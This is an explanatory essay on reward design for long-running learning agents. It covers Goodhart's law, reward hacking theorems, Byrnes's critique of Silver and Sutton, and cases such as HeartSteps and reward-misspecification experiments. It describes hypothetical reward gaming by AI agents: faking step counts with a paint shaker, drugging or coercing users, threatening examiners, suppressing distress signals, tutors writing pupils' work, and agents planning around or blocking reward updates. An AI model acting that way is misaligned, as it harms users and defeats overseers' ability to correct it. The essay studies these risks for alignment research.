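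Small mistakes in the coefficients can have large effects. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) describes an agent that can stay at a useful intermediate stage or go on to its real goal, which brings a large reward M. If the reward function also gives M/20 at the intermediate stage, the agent stays there permanently, because going on to the goal commits it to a very long stretch without reward. Feedback could easily introduce this kind of mistake. If a user is happiest after active weeks, the network might come to reward steps, even though the user walks only to be fit enough to play with a grandchild. Singh and colleagues' creature did benefit from a reward for water, which was also a means, but only within a narrow range that they found by trying thousands of alternatives.

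Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, calculate how much information about people's wishes a fixed reward function must contain before an extremely capable agent can safely maximise it. Roughly, their lower bound is

bits needed ≥ (bits needed to pick out a safe outcome) ÷ (chance that the agent could bring about a given outcome)

Most outcomes are impossible in the agent's actual world, so the reward function has to identify a great many safe outcomes before it is likely to include one the agent can reach. Marklund and colleagues suggest that, for a coding agent, this could require millions or billions of terabytes of information. A rating from 1 to 10 carries at most 3.3 bits, so a year of weekly ratings carries at most 173 bits.

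The bound is less alarming than it looks because it assumes that learning about one outcome reveals little about others. Marklund and colleagues let the agent generalise within groups of similar outcomes but not between them. People's preferences have more structure, so someone who hates exhaustion in March will hate it in June, whatever plan caused it. A developer could also train the reward network on other people's preferences first, so that a new user's 52 ratings only had to personalise it. That would make the proposal much more practical, but most of the reward function would then come from other people.

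More encouragingly, Marklund and colleagues also prove that, however little information is available, an agent trained on some reward function based on it will do more good than an untrained agent, provided it doesn't optimise that function too hard. Fifty-two ratings could therefore be enough for a fitness coach with limited power but far too few for an agent with free access to the user's bank account.

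Developers can also infer satisfaction from what people do. Microsoft Research's *Inferring rewards through interaction* describes a 2023 method that learns how different users show satisfaction, since a click can mean real interest from one person and a weakness for clickbait from another. In Windows Spotlight, which recommends images to millions of people, the method outperformed a hand-designed reward. The method assumes that each person shows satisfaction in a consistent way, that random recommendations rarely please anyone, and that some reactions are already known to be negative. The Spotlight result is encouraging evidence from real users, but people react to a picture in seconds, so it doesn't show that a system could infer satisfaction with a training plan whose effects take months.

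### Complaints that arrive late or never

Exhaustion builds up slowly, so a bad rating can arrive after the agent has changed plans. Suppose the agent notices after four weeks that the user is walking less, and switches from plan A to plan B. The user, still tired, gives the first week of plan B a 3. If the outer process attributes each rating to the current plan, it will lower the weight on sleep, which is the opposite of what the user needs.

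A plan that starts badly, such as hard training, has a similar problem. Even if the agent's discount factor lets it wait for the benefit, an outer process that reacts to the first week's rating may change the reward before the benefit arrives. Updating the reward once a quarter would avoid some of these mistakes but would allow only four corrections a year.

Some harms never produce a complaint. High blood pressure usually has no symptoms, so a user could rate an assistant 9 out of 10 every week while their blood pressure rose. A sensor could detect the rise, but it would affect the reward only if the reward function already gave blood pressure some weight, and high ratings wouldn't lead the outer process to add that weight. Other harms fall on people who don't give the ratings. The patients whom the cost-based health software passed over had little way of knowing it, and a business owner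 may be delighted with profits that come from overcharging customers.

Feedback can also make a good reward function worse. Someone on a crash diet may be thrilled with the first month's weight loss and teach the network to reward more of it. *Experience Is More Than Reward* makes the general point that adapting to misleading feedback can move a reward function further from its purpose.

### The paperclip defence

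In 2003, the philosopher Nick Bostrom described a powerful AI whose only goal is to make paperclips and which uses up the world's resources to do it. Silver and Sutton reply that their agent's reward function could change in response to signs of human concern, long before paperclip production got that far. In his podcast interview, Silver said that once the system had made enough paperclips to cause people distress, it would switch to optimising a different combination of signals.

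Silver and Sutton compare adjusting the reward function to the way people set goals for one another. A manager who sees staff gaming a sales target can change the target. They also expect that an agent could recognise distress and change its own behaviour, and that the time needed for real-world experiments would slow AI's improvement. However, they acknowledge in their chapter that agents working alone for long periods give people fewer opportunities to intervene, and that there is "no guarantee of perfect alignment". Silver said in the interview that he didn't claim to have the answers and that making such a system safe would take an enormous amount of research.

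Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out conditions under which this kind of correction succeeds. In their model, a person cares about several things that compete for limited resources, but the agent's reward includes only some of them. One example is a recommendation service whose designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The total benefit is the sum of the four, and their squares cannot add up to more than 100. The agent is rewarded only for the first two. With invented starting values, and assuming that nothing can fall below zero, its progress might look like this:

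| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Agent's reward | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The reward rises throughout, but the total benefit rises and then falls below where it started. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that, under fairly general conditions, any fixed reward that leaves out something the person cares about eventually makes them worse off. But the gains remain if the person can stop the agent or replace its reward midway.

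"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that regular updates to the reward guarantee improvement if three conditions hold. The agent must be efficient, meaning that it sacrifices things the reward omits, such as diversity or well-being, only when this increases its reward. Each new reward must cover the things that matter most at that moment. And the agent must not change the world too much between updates. Without the efficiency condition, the agent could do unlimited damage for a tiny gain, and the only safe choice would be to switch it off immediately. The model also assumes that the person can see everything that matters and that the agent doesn't interfere with the update.

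The paperclip defence can work in theory, but it depends on how fast the agent acts compared with how fast people notice and respond. Weekly ratings may be frequent enough for walking plans, because a few bad weeks rarely do permanent damage, but an agent that trades shares could lose its user's savings between ratings.

### Whether every reward function is dangerous

Byrnes thinks that adjusting the reward function doesn't address the problem. He pictures the user pressing a "good" or "bad" button, which trains a small learning system to choose coefficients for the 100 signals. The main agent then maximises the resulting reward. Byrnes calls the set of choices "a 100-dimensional snake pit" and argues that if every choice of coefficients would make a powerful agent dangerous, choosing cleverly among them doesn't help.

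Byrnes argues that all the choices of reward are dangerous by considering the most effective strategy for each. An agent rewarded for heart rate, sleep and steps could earn a high reward by forcing its user to exercise and drugging them at night. An agent rewarded for a Spanish exam result could threaten the examiner. Penalizing signs of distress would give the agent a reason to suppress those signs. Byrnes admits that he may have misunderstood the proposal, since Silver and Sutton give few details.

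Even if Byrnes's premise is true, his conclusion doesn't automatically follow. In Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, every incomplete reward leads to disaster if the agent pursues it forever, but a person who keeps replacing one incomplete reward with another can make steady progress. Byrnes is right only if the agent can do irreversible harm before the next update or prevent the update. He argues that a sufficiently capable agent could do both, because it would anticipate the change and plan around it. His objection is therefore strongest against very capable agents, and he agrees that ordinary trial and error works well for today's agents.

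The premise also depends on which reward functions are in the set. Byrnes's 100 coefficients are his own simplification. A large neural network that takes conversations as well as sensor data as input could represent much more complicated rewards, and Byrnes thinks a safe one probably exists, although he says nobody knows how to write it. A small set may not contain a safe reward function, but a larger set is harder to search, and 52 ratings a year may never be enough to find a safe function in it. Silver and Sutton don't explain how they would solve this problem.

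Byrnes allows a partial exception for short-term rewards. An agent that cares only about the user's fitness over the next hour has little reason to seize control of anything, but it also can't make the long-term plans that Silver and Sutton want. Gupta and colleagues' method may offer a compromise. It penalizes high discount factors, so the outer process favors reward functions that lead even a short-sighted agent to do well on the real task. A fitness agent might then be rewarded today for hard training that will improve the user's fitness in three weeks. The agent would not need to plan far ahead, but the outer process would need information about which actions help later. The agent would therefore be unlikely to discover long-term strategies that nobody had thought to reward.

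Byrnes's premise is plausible when the reward is a simple combination of signals and the agent can outwit people. He has not shown that it holds for every reward network, and Silver and Sutton have not shown that human feedback would produce one where it fails.

### Treating the reward as evidence

Silver and Sutton's agent maximises its current reward function until the outer process changes it. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017), in *Inverse Reward Design*, propose an agent that treats the stated reward as evidence about what its designer wants. The agent considers different possible goals and updates their probabilities with Bayes' rule:

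P(goal | stated reward) ∝ P(stated reward | goal) × P(goal)

To use the rule, the agent needs to know, for each possible goal, how likely a designer with that goal would be to choose the stated reward. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) states the method's assumption that designers tend to choose rewards that lead to good behaviour in the environments where they train the agent. The reward may give no useful information about other environments. The paper traces the designer's task to Singh and colleagues' work on choosing good rewards.

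Suppose a developer tests a fitness assistant on students who sleep eight hours a night whatever they do. Rewarding steps alone works well, but rewarding steps and sleep would have produced the same behaviour, so the developer's choice to reward only steps is no evidence that sleep doesn't matter. If the agent gave equal probability to "only steps matter" and "sleep matters too" before the tests, it still does afterwards.

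The assistant then advises a nurse who works night shifts and would sleep two hours less under plan A. Suppose plan A is 5 points better than plan B if only steps matter, and 20 points worse if sleep matters too. On average, plan A is 7.5 points worse, so the assistant recommends plan B. If it took the stated reward literally, it would recommend plan A. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found in experiments that planning cautiously in this way can reduce the harmful side effects of a badly specified reward.

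*Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) lets designers write a separate reward for each environment and treats each reward as a clue to a single underlying goal. It finds that this takes designers less work and gives better results than writing one reward for all the environments at once. Similarly, a fitness user with limited time to give feedback could describe what a good week looks like at work, on holiday and with a cold. These descriptions might reveal more about the user's goal than three ratings would.

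An *assistance game* extends the idea to everything the person does. It is a mathematical model in which a person and an agent share a reward, but only the person knows what it is. The agent has to learn it from the person's requests, choices, complaints and answers, so it has a reason to ask questions. If it asks the nurse whether sleep matters, it can recommend plan A when only steps matter, for a gain of 5 points, and plan B otherwise. At even odds, the answer adds 2.5 points on average, so the agent should ask unless the interruption lowers the reward by more than that. Silver and Sutton's agent would ask only if asking increased its current reward, and a reward for steps alone would already favour plan A.

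Assistance games have their own difficulties. The agent needs an accurate model of how people's words and choices relate to what they want. If it mistakes politeness for satisfaction, more conversations will make it more confident in the wrong goal. It also needs to start with a set of possible goals that includes the right one. If it has never considered that the nurse needs to be alert enough to drive home, it can't learn this from any answer about steps. Calculating probabilities over every goal a person might have is also far harder than choosing between two.

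Silver and Sutton could borrow part of this approach. Their outer process could keep all the reward functions that fit the user's ratings, instead of only the best one, and the agent could avoid any plan that would be disastrous under at least one of them. But with 100 coefficients and 52 ratings, so many reward functions would fit that the agent might reject almost every plan.

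## Why optimising a metric separates it from its purpose

People who walk more are usually fitter, so a step count is a reasonable *proxy* for fitness, meaning a measurable quantity that stands in for what someone wants. The proxy becomes less reliable once an agent searches for whatever produces the highest count. The economist Charles Goodhart described this kind of breakdown in monetary policy in 1975. The best-known version of *Goodhart's law* comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure."

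### Four ways to break a step counter

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, separate four mechanisms, and a step counter can suffer from all of them.

The *regressional* effect comes from ordinary measurement error. A tracker miscounts a little, and the assistant tries many plans and keeps the one with the highest count. That plan is probably good, but the tracker probably also overcounted it, so its score tends to overstate its real benefit. This happens with any imperfect measure, even if nobody makes a mistake or cheats.

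The *extremal* effect appears when optimisation goes beyond the range in which anyone checked the proxy. Suppose a developer studies people who walk between 3,000 and 12,000 steps a day and finds that those who walk more are fitter. An agent that pushes its user towards 40,000 steps may cause a stress fracture. Either the developer fitted a straight line to a curved relationship, or the relationship changes at some point, such as where walking starts to cause injury. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares this to the difference between interpolation and extrapolation, and notes that the extremal effect is harder to anticipate than the regressional effect.

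The *causal* effect arises when changing the measure doesn't change the goal. Byrnes gives the example of an agent that takes its user's tracker and attaches it to a paint shaker, so the count rises sharply while the user sits on the sofa. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives a less blatant example. Informative answers tend to be longer, so RLHF may reward length, and the chatbot then gives longer answers that are no better.

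The *adversarial* effect requires a second party with its own goal. If the assistant recommends walking apps based on how many steps their users record, a developer who wants customers can make the app overcount. An incentive can also create the problem, as when an insurer offers a discount for 10,000 steps a day and a customer clips the tracker to a dog. Manheim and Garrabrant call this a cobra effect, after a possibly untrue story that people in colonial India bred cobras to collect a British reward for dead ones.

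In Manheim and Garrabrant's scheme, the paint shaker could count as causal or adversarial, depending on how one regards the agent. If the agent is merely its user's tool, the effect is causal, because whoever relies on the metric is also manipulating it. If the agent pursues steps for itself, the effect is adversarial, because an agent with an incentive is manipulating the metric. This matters for fixing the problem, because a simple check for implausible counts would stop a tool that had stumbled on the trick, but an agent pursuing steps might look for a way around the check.

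### How much of a high score is real

The regressional effect has a simple formula. Let V be a plan's true value to the user and M its score:

M = V + error

Suppose that V and the error are independent, that both follow a normal distribution centred on zero, and that both have a variance of 1. An average plan then has a true value of zero, and about one plan in 430 scores 4 or more. The expected true value of a plan that scores exactly 4 is

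E[V | M = 4] = 4 × variance of V ÷ (variance of V + variance of error) = 4 × 1 ÷ (1 + 1) = 2

On average, half of a plan's score is error, because large errors are as common as large benefits. A plan that scores 6 therefore has an expected true value of 3. The agent still does better, on average, by choosing plans with higher scores.

*Embedded Agency* suggests that this is the easiest Goodhart effect to correct, by using Bayes' rule to discount each score according to its reliability. The discount can change which plan comes first only if some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose one plan scores 4 after a single week and another averages 3 over four weeks, which cuts its error variance to a quarter. The first has an expected value of 2 and the second 3 × 1 ÷ 1.25 = 2.4, so the second is the better choice.

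### When extreme scores bring no gain

Errors with a *heavy tail* are sometimes enormous, while normally distributed errors almost never are. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) shows what happens when an agent selects for heavy-tailed errors.

Keep V as before, but suppose the chance of an error larger than x is 1 ÷ x³ for any x above 1. One plan in 8,000 then has an error above 20, while a true value of even 10 would turn up about once in 10²³ plans. Almost every plan that scores above 20 is therefore an ordinary plan with a huge error:

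| Plans selected | Expected true value |
|---|---|
| All plans | 0 |
| Score above 4 | 1.1 |
| Score above 20 | 0.15 |
| Score above 100 | 0.03 |

Moderate selection helps, but extreme selection gives up nearly all of the gain.

Kwa and colleagues prove that, as the required score rises, the expected V returns to its average over all plans if four conditions hold. V must be independent of the error, have a finite average, and have a much thinner tail than the error. The error must also be *subexponential*, which roughly means that a very large total of several errors usually comes from a single extreme one. The name "catastrophic Goodhart" is a little misleading, since the user ends up, on average, as well off as with a random plan.

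They also prove that the expected V grows without limit as the required score rises, provided that the error is independent of V, the error's tail is thin enough, and V has no upper limit.

The error's independence from V matters a great deal. In one of their counterexamples, V has a variance of 1, and the tracker measures plans perfectly except when V is between −1 and 1, where its errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 2. The errors have no heavy tails and average zero at every level of V. Yet a score of 8 requires either a true value of 8, which practically never happens, or a mediocre plan with an error of at least 7. The second is far more common, so selecting for extremely high scores finds mediocre plans.

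Some grounded signals are safer than others. Nobody can sleep more than 24 hours a day, so errors in a sleep reading can't be enormous. Financial returns, however, are known to have heavy tails. Kwa and colleagues point out that capping a trading agent's reward would remove its incentive to consider huge gains and losses, which often matter most to the investor. Step counts seem safe while a person is wearing the tracker, but a machine that registered 300 steps a minute would record 432,000 a day. Capping the rewarded count at 15,000 steps would limit the error in the reward, but the machine would still reach the cap in 50 minutes.

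*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) estimates how selective a decision-maker can safely be when errors have heavy tails. If the proxy and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, choosing from less than about the top half of options can already be counterproductive. At 0.99 the limit is the top 14%, and choosing safely from the top 1% requires a correlation of 0.99995. Few health measures come close to that correlation. When errors are normally distributed, El-Mhamdi and Hoang find only a very weak effect.

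### Whether two rewards can always agree

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask whether a proxy could ever mislead, however unlikely that is. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose a household wants three rooms cleaned and values them equally. A robot rewarded for cleaning the attic and the bedroom can never earn more reward by cleaning fewer rooms. A robot rewarded only for the attic can, because it earns more for cleaning the attic alone than for cleaning both of the other rooms.

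Proxies become much harder to make safe once the agent can choose at random between actions. Take three training plans with these invented values:

| | True value | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Rest | 0 | 0 |
| Moderate training | 6 | 3 |
| Hard training | 10 | 10 |
| Coin toss between rest and hard training | 5 | 5 |

The reward ranks the first three plans correctly, but it ranks the coin toss above moderate training, which would be better for the user. The reward would avoid every such reversal only if the gaps between rewards were proportional to the gaps between true values.

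Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that, if the agent can vary its action probabilities continuously, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank every policy identically or one of them gives every policy the same value. The theorem assumes a finite number of situations and actions and a reward that depends only on the current ones, but it applies wherever the reward comes from. A grounded reward would therefore have to reproduce the user's trade-offs exactly, which measures of heart rate, sleep and steps won't do.

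For a finite list of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues prove that a useful unhackable proxy always exists, although *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) corrects the theorem to exclude the case in which all the policies amount to different mixtures of the same two. A developer who limited the assistant to twenty approved plans might therefore find a safe reward, but the assistant could no longer discover plans that nobody had thought of, and such discovery is much of the appeal of Silver and Sutton's proposal. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) proves an even narrower guarantee, which compares only the best policy under a repaired reward with one reference policy.

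*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* extends the problem to planning. Even with a perfect reward, an agent whose world model underestimates recovery time could prefer a plan that leaves its user worse off. The paper proves that if policies can vary continuously, a world model whose errors change the ranking of policies will reverse the order of some pair, unless it rates every policy as equally good. It also derives a planning horizon within which an agent can avoid a relaxed version of the problem. Silver and Sutton want agents that plan over months or years, so they may have to accept more of this risk.

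These theorems show that a reversal exists, but they don't show that training will lead to it. Skalse and colleagues call their own definition "arguably too strict". For example, a dishwashing robot's reward ranks washing some dishes above solving climate change and leaving dirty plates in the sink, but the robot is very unlikely to discover how to solve climate change.

### What the reward omits and when to stop

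Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's warning about incomplete rewards applies when further improvements eventually bring less benefit or require more resources, and when something the reward omits can fall far enough. If optimisation settles on a final state, everything the reward omits ends up at its minimum.

A fitness assistant rewarded only for steps fits the description quite well. Walking and sleep have to share the same 24 hours, the twelve-thousandth step does less good than the two-thousandth, and sleep can fall to harmful levels. How far it falls depends on what the assistant controls. A user will ignore advice to sleep four hours a night, which limits the harm, but an assistant that controlled the alarm clock and the calendar could reduce sleep much more.

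One of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's remedies is to make the agent keep everything outside its reward constant, so the user would get more steps without losing sleep, money or evenings with friends. In their model, any increase in reward is then a real improvement. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that combining this rule with regular updates leads to the best possible outcome. At each update, the person lets the agent trade only between the thing that currently brings the most benefit per unit of resources and the thing that brings the least. Both versions require the agent to recognise and protect things that nobody included in its reward, and grounded signals help only if some sensor measures those things.

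Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, study a simpler remedy, stopping training early. They created small simulated environments, including grids, trees and random networks of up to 512 situations. In each, they chose a true reward at random, made a series of proxies increasingly different from it, and optimised the proxies with increasing strength. In 19.3% of the experiments, the true reward peaked and then fell.

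The paper explains this geometrically. A policy can be described by how often it takes each action in each situation, which makes it a point in a space with many dimensions. All the possible policies form a solid with flat faces, and a reward function is a direction in that space. Training moves the policy in the proxy's direction until it hits a face, and then along the face. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is less than 90 degrees, both improve at first. Once the policy has to turn, its new direction may still raise the proxy while lowering the true reward. In the fitness example, the time for extra steps comes first from idle time and, once that runs out, from sleep.

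This leads to a stopping rule. Suppose the developer knows that the true reward is within 30 degrees of the proxy. Any movement less than 60 degrees from the proxy's direction must then improve the true reward too, because it is less than 90 degrees from the true reward's direction. Training should stop when the proxy can only be raised by moving at 60 degrees or more from its direction. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this rule prevents the true reward from falling. However, training will sometimes stop when it could safely have continued, because the rule has to work for every possible true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy.

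The rule requires a complete description of a finite environment and a reliable limit on the angle, and grounding provides neither. Comparing step counts with endurance tests could give a rough estimate of the angle for ordinary plans, but the data would not cover plans like the paint shaker. A developer could still use a cruder version of the rule and stop training when users' results on an outside endurance test begin to fall.

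Karwowski and colleagues also found smaller drops in agents that gave less weight to future rewards, which fits Byrnes's partial exception for short-term goals.

### Whether more signals help

Silver and Sutton's reward function would combine many signals, and statistics gives some support for this. Return to normal errors with a variance of 1, and suppose a plan's average score across several signals is 4. Its expected true value depends on whether the signals make the same mistakes:

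| Number of signals | Errors fully independent | Half of the error variance shared |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 4 | 3.2 | 2.5 |
| 16 | 3.8 | 2.6 |
| Unlimited | 4.0 | 2.7 |

Averaging several metrics, like averaging repeated readings from one sensor, cancels independent errors but not shared ones. Three wristbands would all still miss the walks with the pram. Heart rate, sleep and steps make different errors from day to day, but none of them measures loneliness. An agent could therefore improve all three by filling a user's evenings with solitary walks and early nights.

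One signal can also be used to check another. If the tracker were attached to a paint shaker, it would record thousands of steps without the heartbeat pattern that should accompany them, and a reward function could exclude those steps. But signals that look independent in ordinary use may share a weakness that an agent can exploit. For example, if a fitter friend wore the tracker, the recorded steps, sleep and heart rate would all improve.

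Disagreement between estimates can also be a warning. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (Singha, 2026) presents a method that reduces the reward wherever several value estimates differ or simulated human raters disagree. The method cut reward hacking by up to 93.6% in simulated tasks. It assumes that low measured uncertainty means the possible error in the reward is small. That assumption fails when every signal shares the same gap, because the estimates can agree perfectly and all be wrong.

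Exact checkers also have shared gaps. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes reward functions as a form of compression that gives very different behaviours the same score. A checker that evaluates only the final answer to a mathematics problem gives full marks to both a careful derivation and a lucky guess with invented working. A second checker helps only if it checks the working. The best signal to add is therefore one that measures something the existing ones miss, even if it is noisier.

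### How mild the effects can be

One reason for optimism is that many useful agents need little optimisation. With independent normal errors of the same variance as V, an assistant that tries 20 plans and keeps the highest-scoring one can expect a true value of about 1.3. If it tries 10,000, it can expect about 2.7. Further search keeps raising the expected true value, but with diminishing returns. About four in five of the simulated experiments by Karwowski and colleagues showed no fall in true reward. Their proxies were random mathematical variations, not measures that a designer had chosen, so the proportion doesn't carry over to real metrics.

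Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, show that some of this optimism survives without independence. Let a be the variance of V, b the variance of the error and c their covariance, which is positive if the tracker tends to overrate good plans and negative if it tends to underrate them. If V and the error are jointly normal, the expected true value of plans that score above a high threshold m is approximately

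m × (a + c) ÷ (a + b + 2c)

As long as V varies more than the error, this is positive and keeps growing with m, but the correlation between score and true value among the selected plans shrinks towards zero. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this *benign*. The score is no longer much help in identifying the best of the top plans, but all of them are very good.

The same paper contains a much worse case, in which the error has a heavy tail and is usually largest for the least valuable plans. A tracker might behave like this if it counted bumps in the road as steps and gave its highest counts to people who drove all day. In one version, the average plan has a true value of 1, but plans that score above 100 have an expected value of about 0.0001, close to the lowest possible. Surprisingly, a thinner tail makes the expected value fall faster, because extreme errors then come only from even worse plans.

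Dependence between errors and quality may already be a problem in practice. Kwa and colleagues tested two networks that score chatbot answers and found their scores broadly consistent with thin tails. If the errors were also independent of quality, harder optimisation should have kept improving the answers. But in earlier experiments with such networks, quality eventually declined, and Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that errors and quality are related. Better proxies do help, since larger scoring networks and more training data made the decline in those experiments less steep.

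Avoiding optimisation altogether also has a drawback. *The Theoretical Reward Learning Research Agenda* agrees with Silver and Sutton that imitation alone keeps an agent close to human performance. It examines how close a proxy must be to the true goal, and whether the losses from a given error grow smoothly or suddenly. The benign results are a reasonable guide for a fitness coach choosing among ordinary exercise plans, but a poor one for an agent that can change the conditions that made its signals reliable. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommender whose suggestions altered its user's preferences, and found that even this simple feedback loop could make further optimisation harmful. A test on fixed past data would have missed the problem, because the recommender had not yet changed the user who produced the data.

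## What happened when health measures, exam results and profit became targets

Hospitals, schools and companies pursued health measures, exam results and profit long before anyone proposed training agents on them. Developers have since set similar targets for AI systems, including a walking app rewarded for its users' steps and language models told to make money from a vending machine.

### Health: a drug trial and a walking app

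In the 1980s, doctors knew that people with frequent irregular heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and many prescribed drugs that suppress such beats. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) compared some of these drugs with a placebo. The drugs suppressed the irregular beats, but patients who took them died at a higher rate than those who took the placebo. This was a causal Goodhart effect, because improving the measure did not improve survival, the outcome it stood for.

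An agent rewarded for regular heartbeats would have learned to prescribe the drugs, and the readings from each new patient would have supported that choice. Deaths might not have lowered its reward, since a patient who dies stops sending readings. CAST exposed the harm because it counted deaths and had a placebo group.

A walking app called HeartSteps has a better record and is much closer to the fitness assistant that Silver and Sutton imagine. *Did we personalize?* (Ghosh, Kim and colleagues, 2023) describes a clinical trial of the app with 91 people who had stage 1 hypertension, a mild form of high blood pressure. Each person wore a step tracker for a week and then installed the app. At five daily times that the user had chosen, the app either sent a suggestion to get moving or sent nothing. For the first week it chose at random, with a one-in-four chance of sending a suggestion. After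 that, a learning algorithm chose.

The algorithm's reward was the logarithm of the number of steps the user took in the next 30 minutes. Every doubling of steps therefore adds the same reward, so going from 100 steps to 200 adds as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000. This favours getting inactive people to start walking over lengthening a walk they have already started. It also limits the effect of inflated step counts. If a paint shaker raised a count from 900 steps to 9,000, it would add no more reward than a user who went from 90 steps to 900.

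Before each decision, the algorithm estimates how much a suggestion would add to the reward in the user's current situation, and how uncertain that estimate is. It uses these to calculate the probability that sending is better than not sending, and sends with that probability, kept between 20% and 80%. For example, if the estimated benefit is as large as its standard error, the probability is 84%, so the algorithm sends 80% of the time. A user who never responds to suggestions still gets about one a day, and a user who always responds gets about four.

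A reward that covers half an hour can't capture whether a user is getting tired of the app. *Reinforcement Learning in the Real World* (2026), a survey that uses HeartSteps as a case study, warns that frequent messages can burden people, teach them to ignore the messages and lead them to give up. The designers therefore used their own knowledge of this delayed harm to add a correction by hand. The app keeps a running "dosage", which goes up by 1 with each suggestion and shrinks by 5% at each decision time, so a suggestion still counts for about 77% of its original weight a day later and 17% a week later. The dosage affects how much benefit a suggestion must offer before the algorithm favours sending it.

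Early results were encouraging. *Personalized HeartSteps* (2019) reports on the first eight users of a pilot, who had taken part for 18 to 75 days. In the first week, when the app sent nothing, they averaged 288 steps in the half hour after each decision time. In later weeks they averaged 125 more. Seven of the eight increased their steps, by 57 to 243, and the eighth took 38 fewer. But the pilot had no control group, so some of the increase may have come from better weather or enthusiasm for a new gadget. A half-hour count also doesn't show whether a walk was extra or one the user would otherwise have taken in the evening.

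An algorithm can appear to have learned what works for a user when it has not. For one user in the larger trial, the algorithm predicted a benefit from suggestions at almost every decision after the first few days. But its own random choices determine what data it gets, so early chance results could produce the same pattern. To test for this, Ghosh and colleagues simulated each user as someone for whom suggestions made no difference, ran the algorithm on each simulation 500 times and counted how often an equally striking pattern appeared. A developer who sees an agent's predicted reward rising for a particular user needs a test like this before telling the user that the agent has adapted to them.

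HeartSteps also had very few ways to go wrong. It could only send or withhold a message, which the user could ignore. It couldn't rearrange anyone's calendar or tamper with the tracker. Silver and Sutton's assistant would be able to take many more actions, so the app's good behaviour is weak evidence about how that assistant would behave with the same reward.

### When larger agents pursue a health score

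*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) studied how the results change as agents become more capable. In one simulated task, an agent controlled the blood sugar of a patient with type 1 diabetes. Every five minutes, the agent saw the past four hours of glucose readings and insulin doses and decided how much insulin to give. Its reward came from a medical score for the risk of dangerously low blood sugar.

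Agents with larger neural networks reduced the risk further than smaller ones, but they also used more insulin. Pan and colleagues treated a low expected cost for the patient as the true goal. They priced an emergency hospital visit at $1,350 and a unit of insulin at $0.32, so one visit cost as much as about 4,200 units. The larger agents' extra insulin cost more than the visits it prevented, so their treatment was worse by this standard.

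Pan and colleagues count this as a misaligned reward, but the patient's measured health risk went down. The treatment is worse only for someone who would accept more risk to save money. This reverses the problem in the hospital software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied, where cost was a poor substitute for health.

The same question of whose goal counts arises in a second task, where agents set the level of social distancing in a simulated epidemic. Their reward covered public health and the economy but left out political cost. The larger agent tightened restrictions earlier than the smaller one, which kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low. Pan and colleagues criticize this policy because the public might resent strict rules before there are clear signs of infection. Many epidemiologists would probably have praised it.

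In a traffic simulation, Pan and colleagues rewarded agents for the average speed of the cars, although the goal was short journeys. Agents with smaller neural networks merged their car onto the motorway, which slowed the others slightly. Those with larger networks stopped it on the slip road, which kept motorway traffic moving fast but left the passengers stuck.

Pan and colleagues tested nine imperfect rewards. With five of them, more capable agents did worse on the true goal, and in four of those cases the decline came suddenly at a certain network size. In most of the tasks, the reward and the true goal were still positively correlated. A developer who tested only the smaller traffic agents would have had no warning. Pan and colleagues also tried three automatic detectors that compared each agent's actions with those of a trusted one, and each detector performed close to chance on at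 least one task.

### Exams: which questions the pupil can answer

An exam tests a sample of a subject. Suppose a tutor has 40 lessons for a course with 40 topics, and the exam always draws its questions from the same ten. One lesson on a topic raises a pupil's chance of answering correctly from 40% to 80%, and four lessons raise it to 95%. (The figures are invented.)

| | Exam score | Score on the whole course |
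|---|---|---|
| One lesson on every topic | 80% | 80% |
| Four lessons on each of the ten exam topics | 95% | 54% |

A tutor rewarded for the exam result would choose the second plan. The pupil's exam score would improve, and only a different test would show how little of the course they knew. If the exam drew unpredictably on all 40 topics, the first plan would produce a higher score and the reward would favour good teaching. Examiners can therefore correct this failure by changing the exam rather than the tutor, but a step count is harder to fix in this way.

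Some teachers whose schools depended on test results have altered their pupils' answers. An AI tutor with access to graded work could do something similar, such as writing the pupil's coursework. A supervised exam protects against this because the pupil sits it without the tutor and someone else marks it. In that respect, exam results are a better reward than most signals a tutor could collect itself.

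But pupils rarely sit supervised exams. A tutor that received one result per pupil per year would learn slowly, so its developer would be tempted to add quizzes between exams. If the tutor also wrote the quizzes, it could raise its reward by making them easier. One year's results may also be a poor measure of the teaching, as the New York teacher's erratic scores showed.

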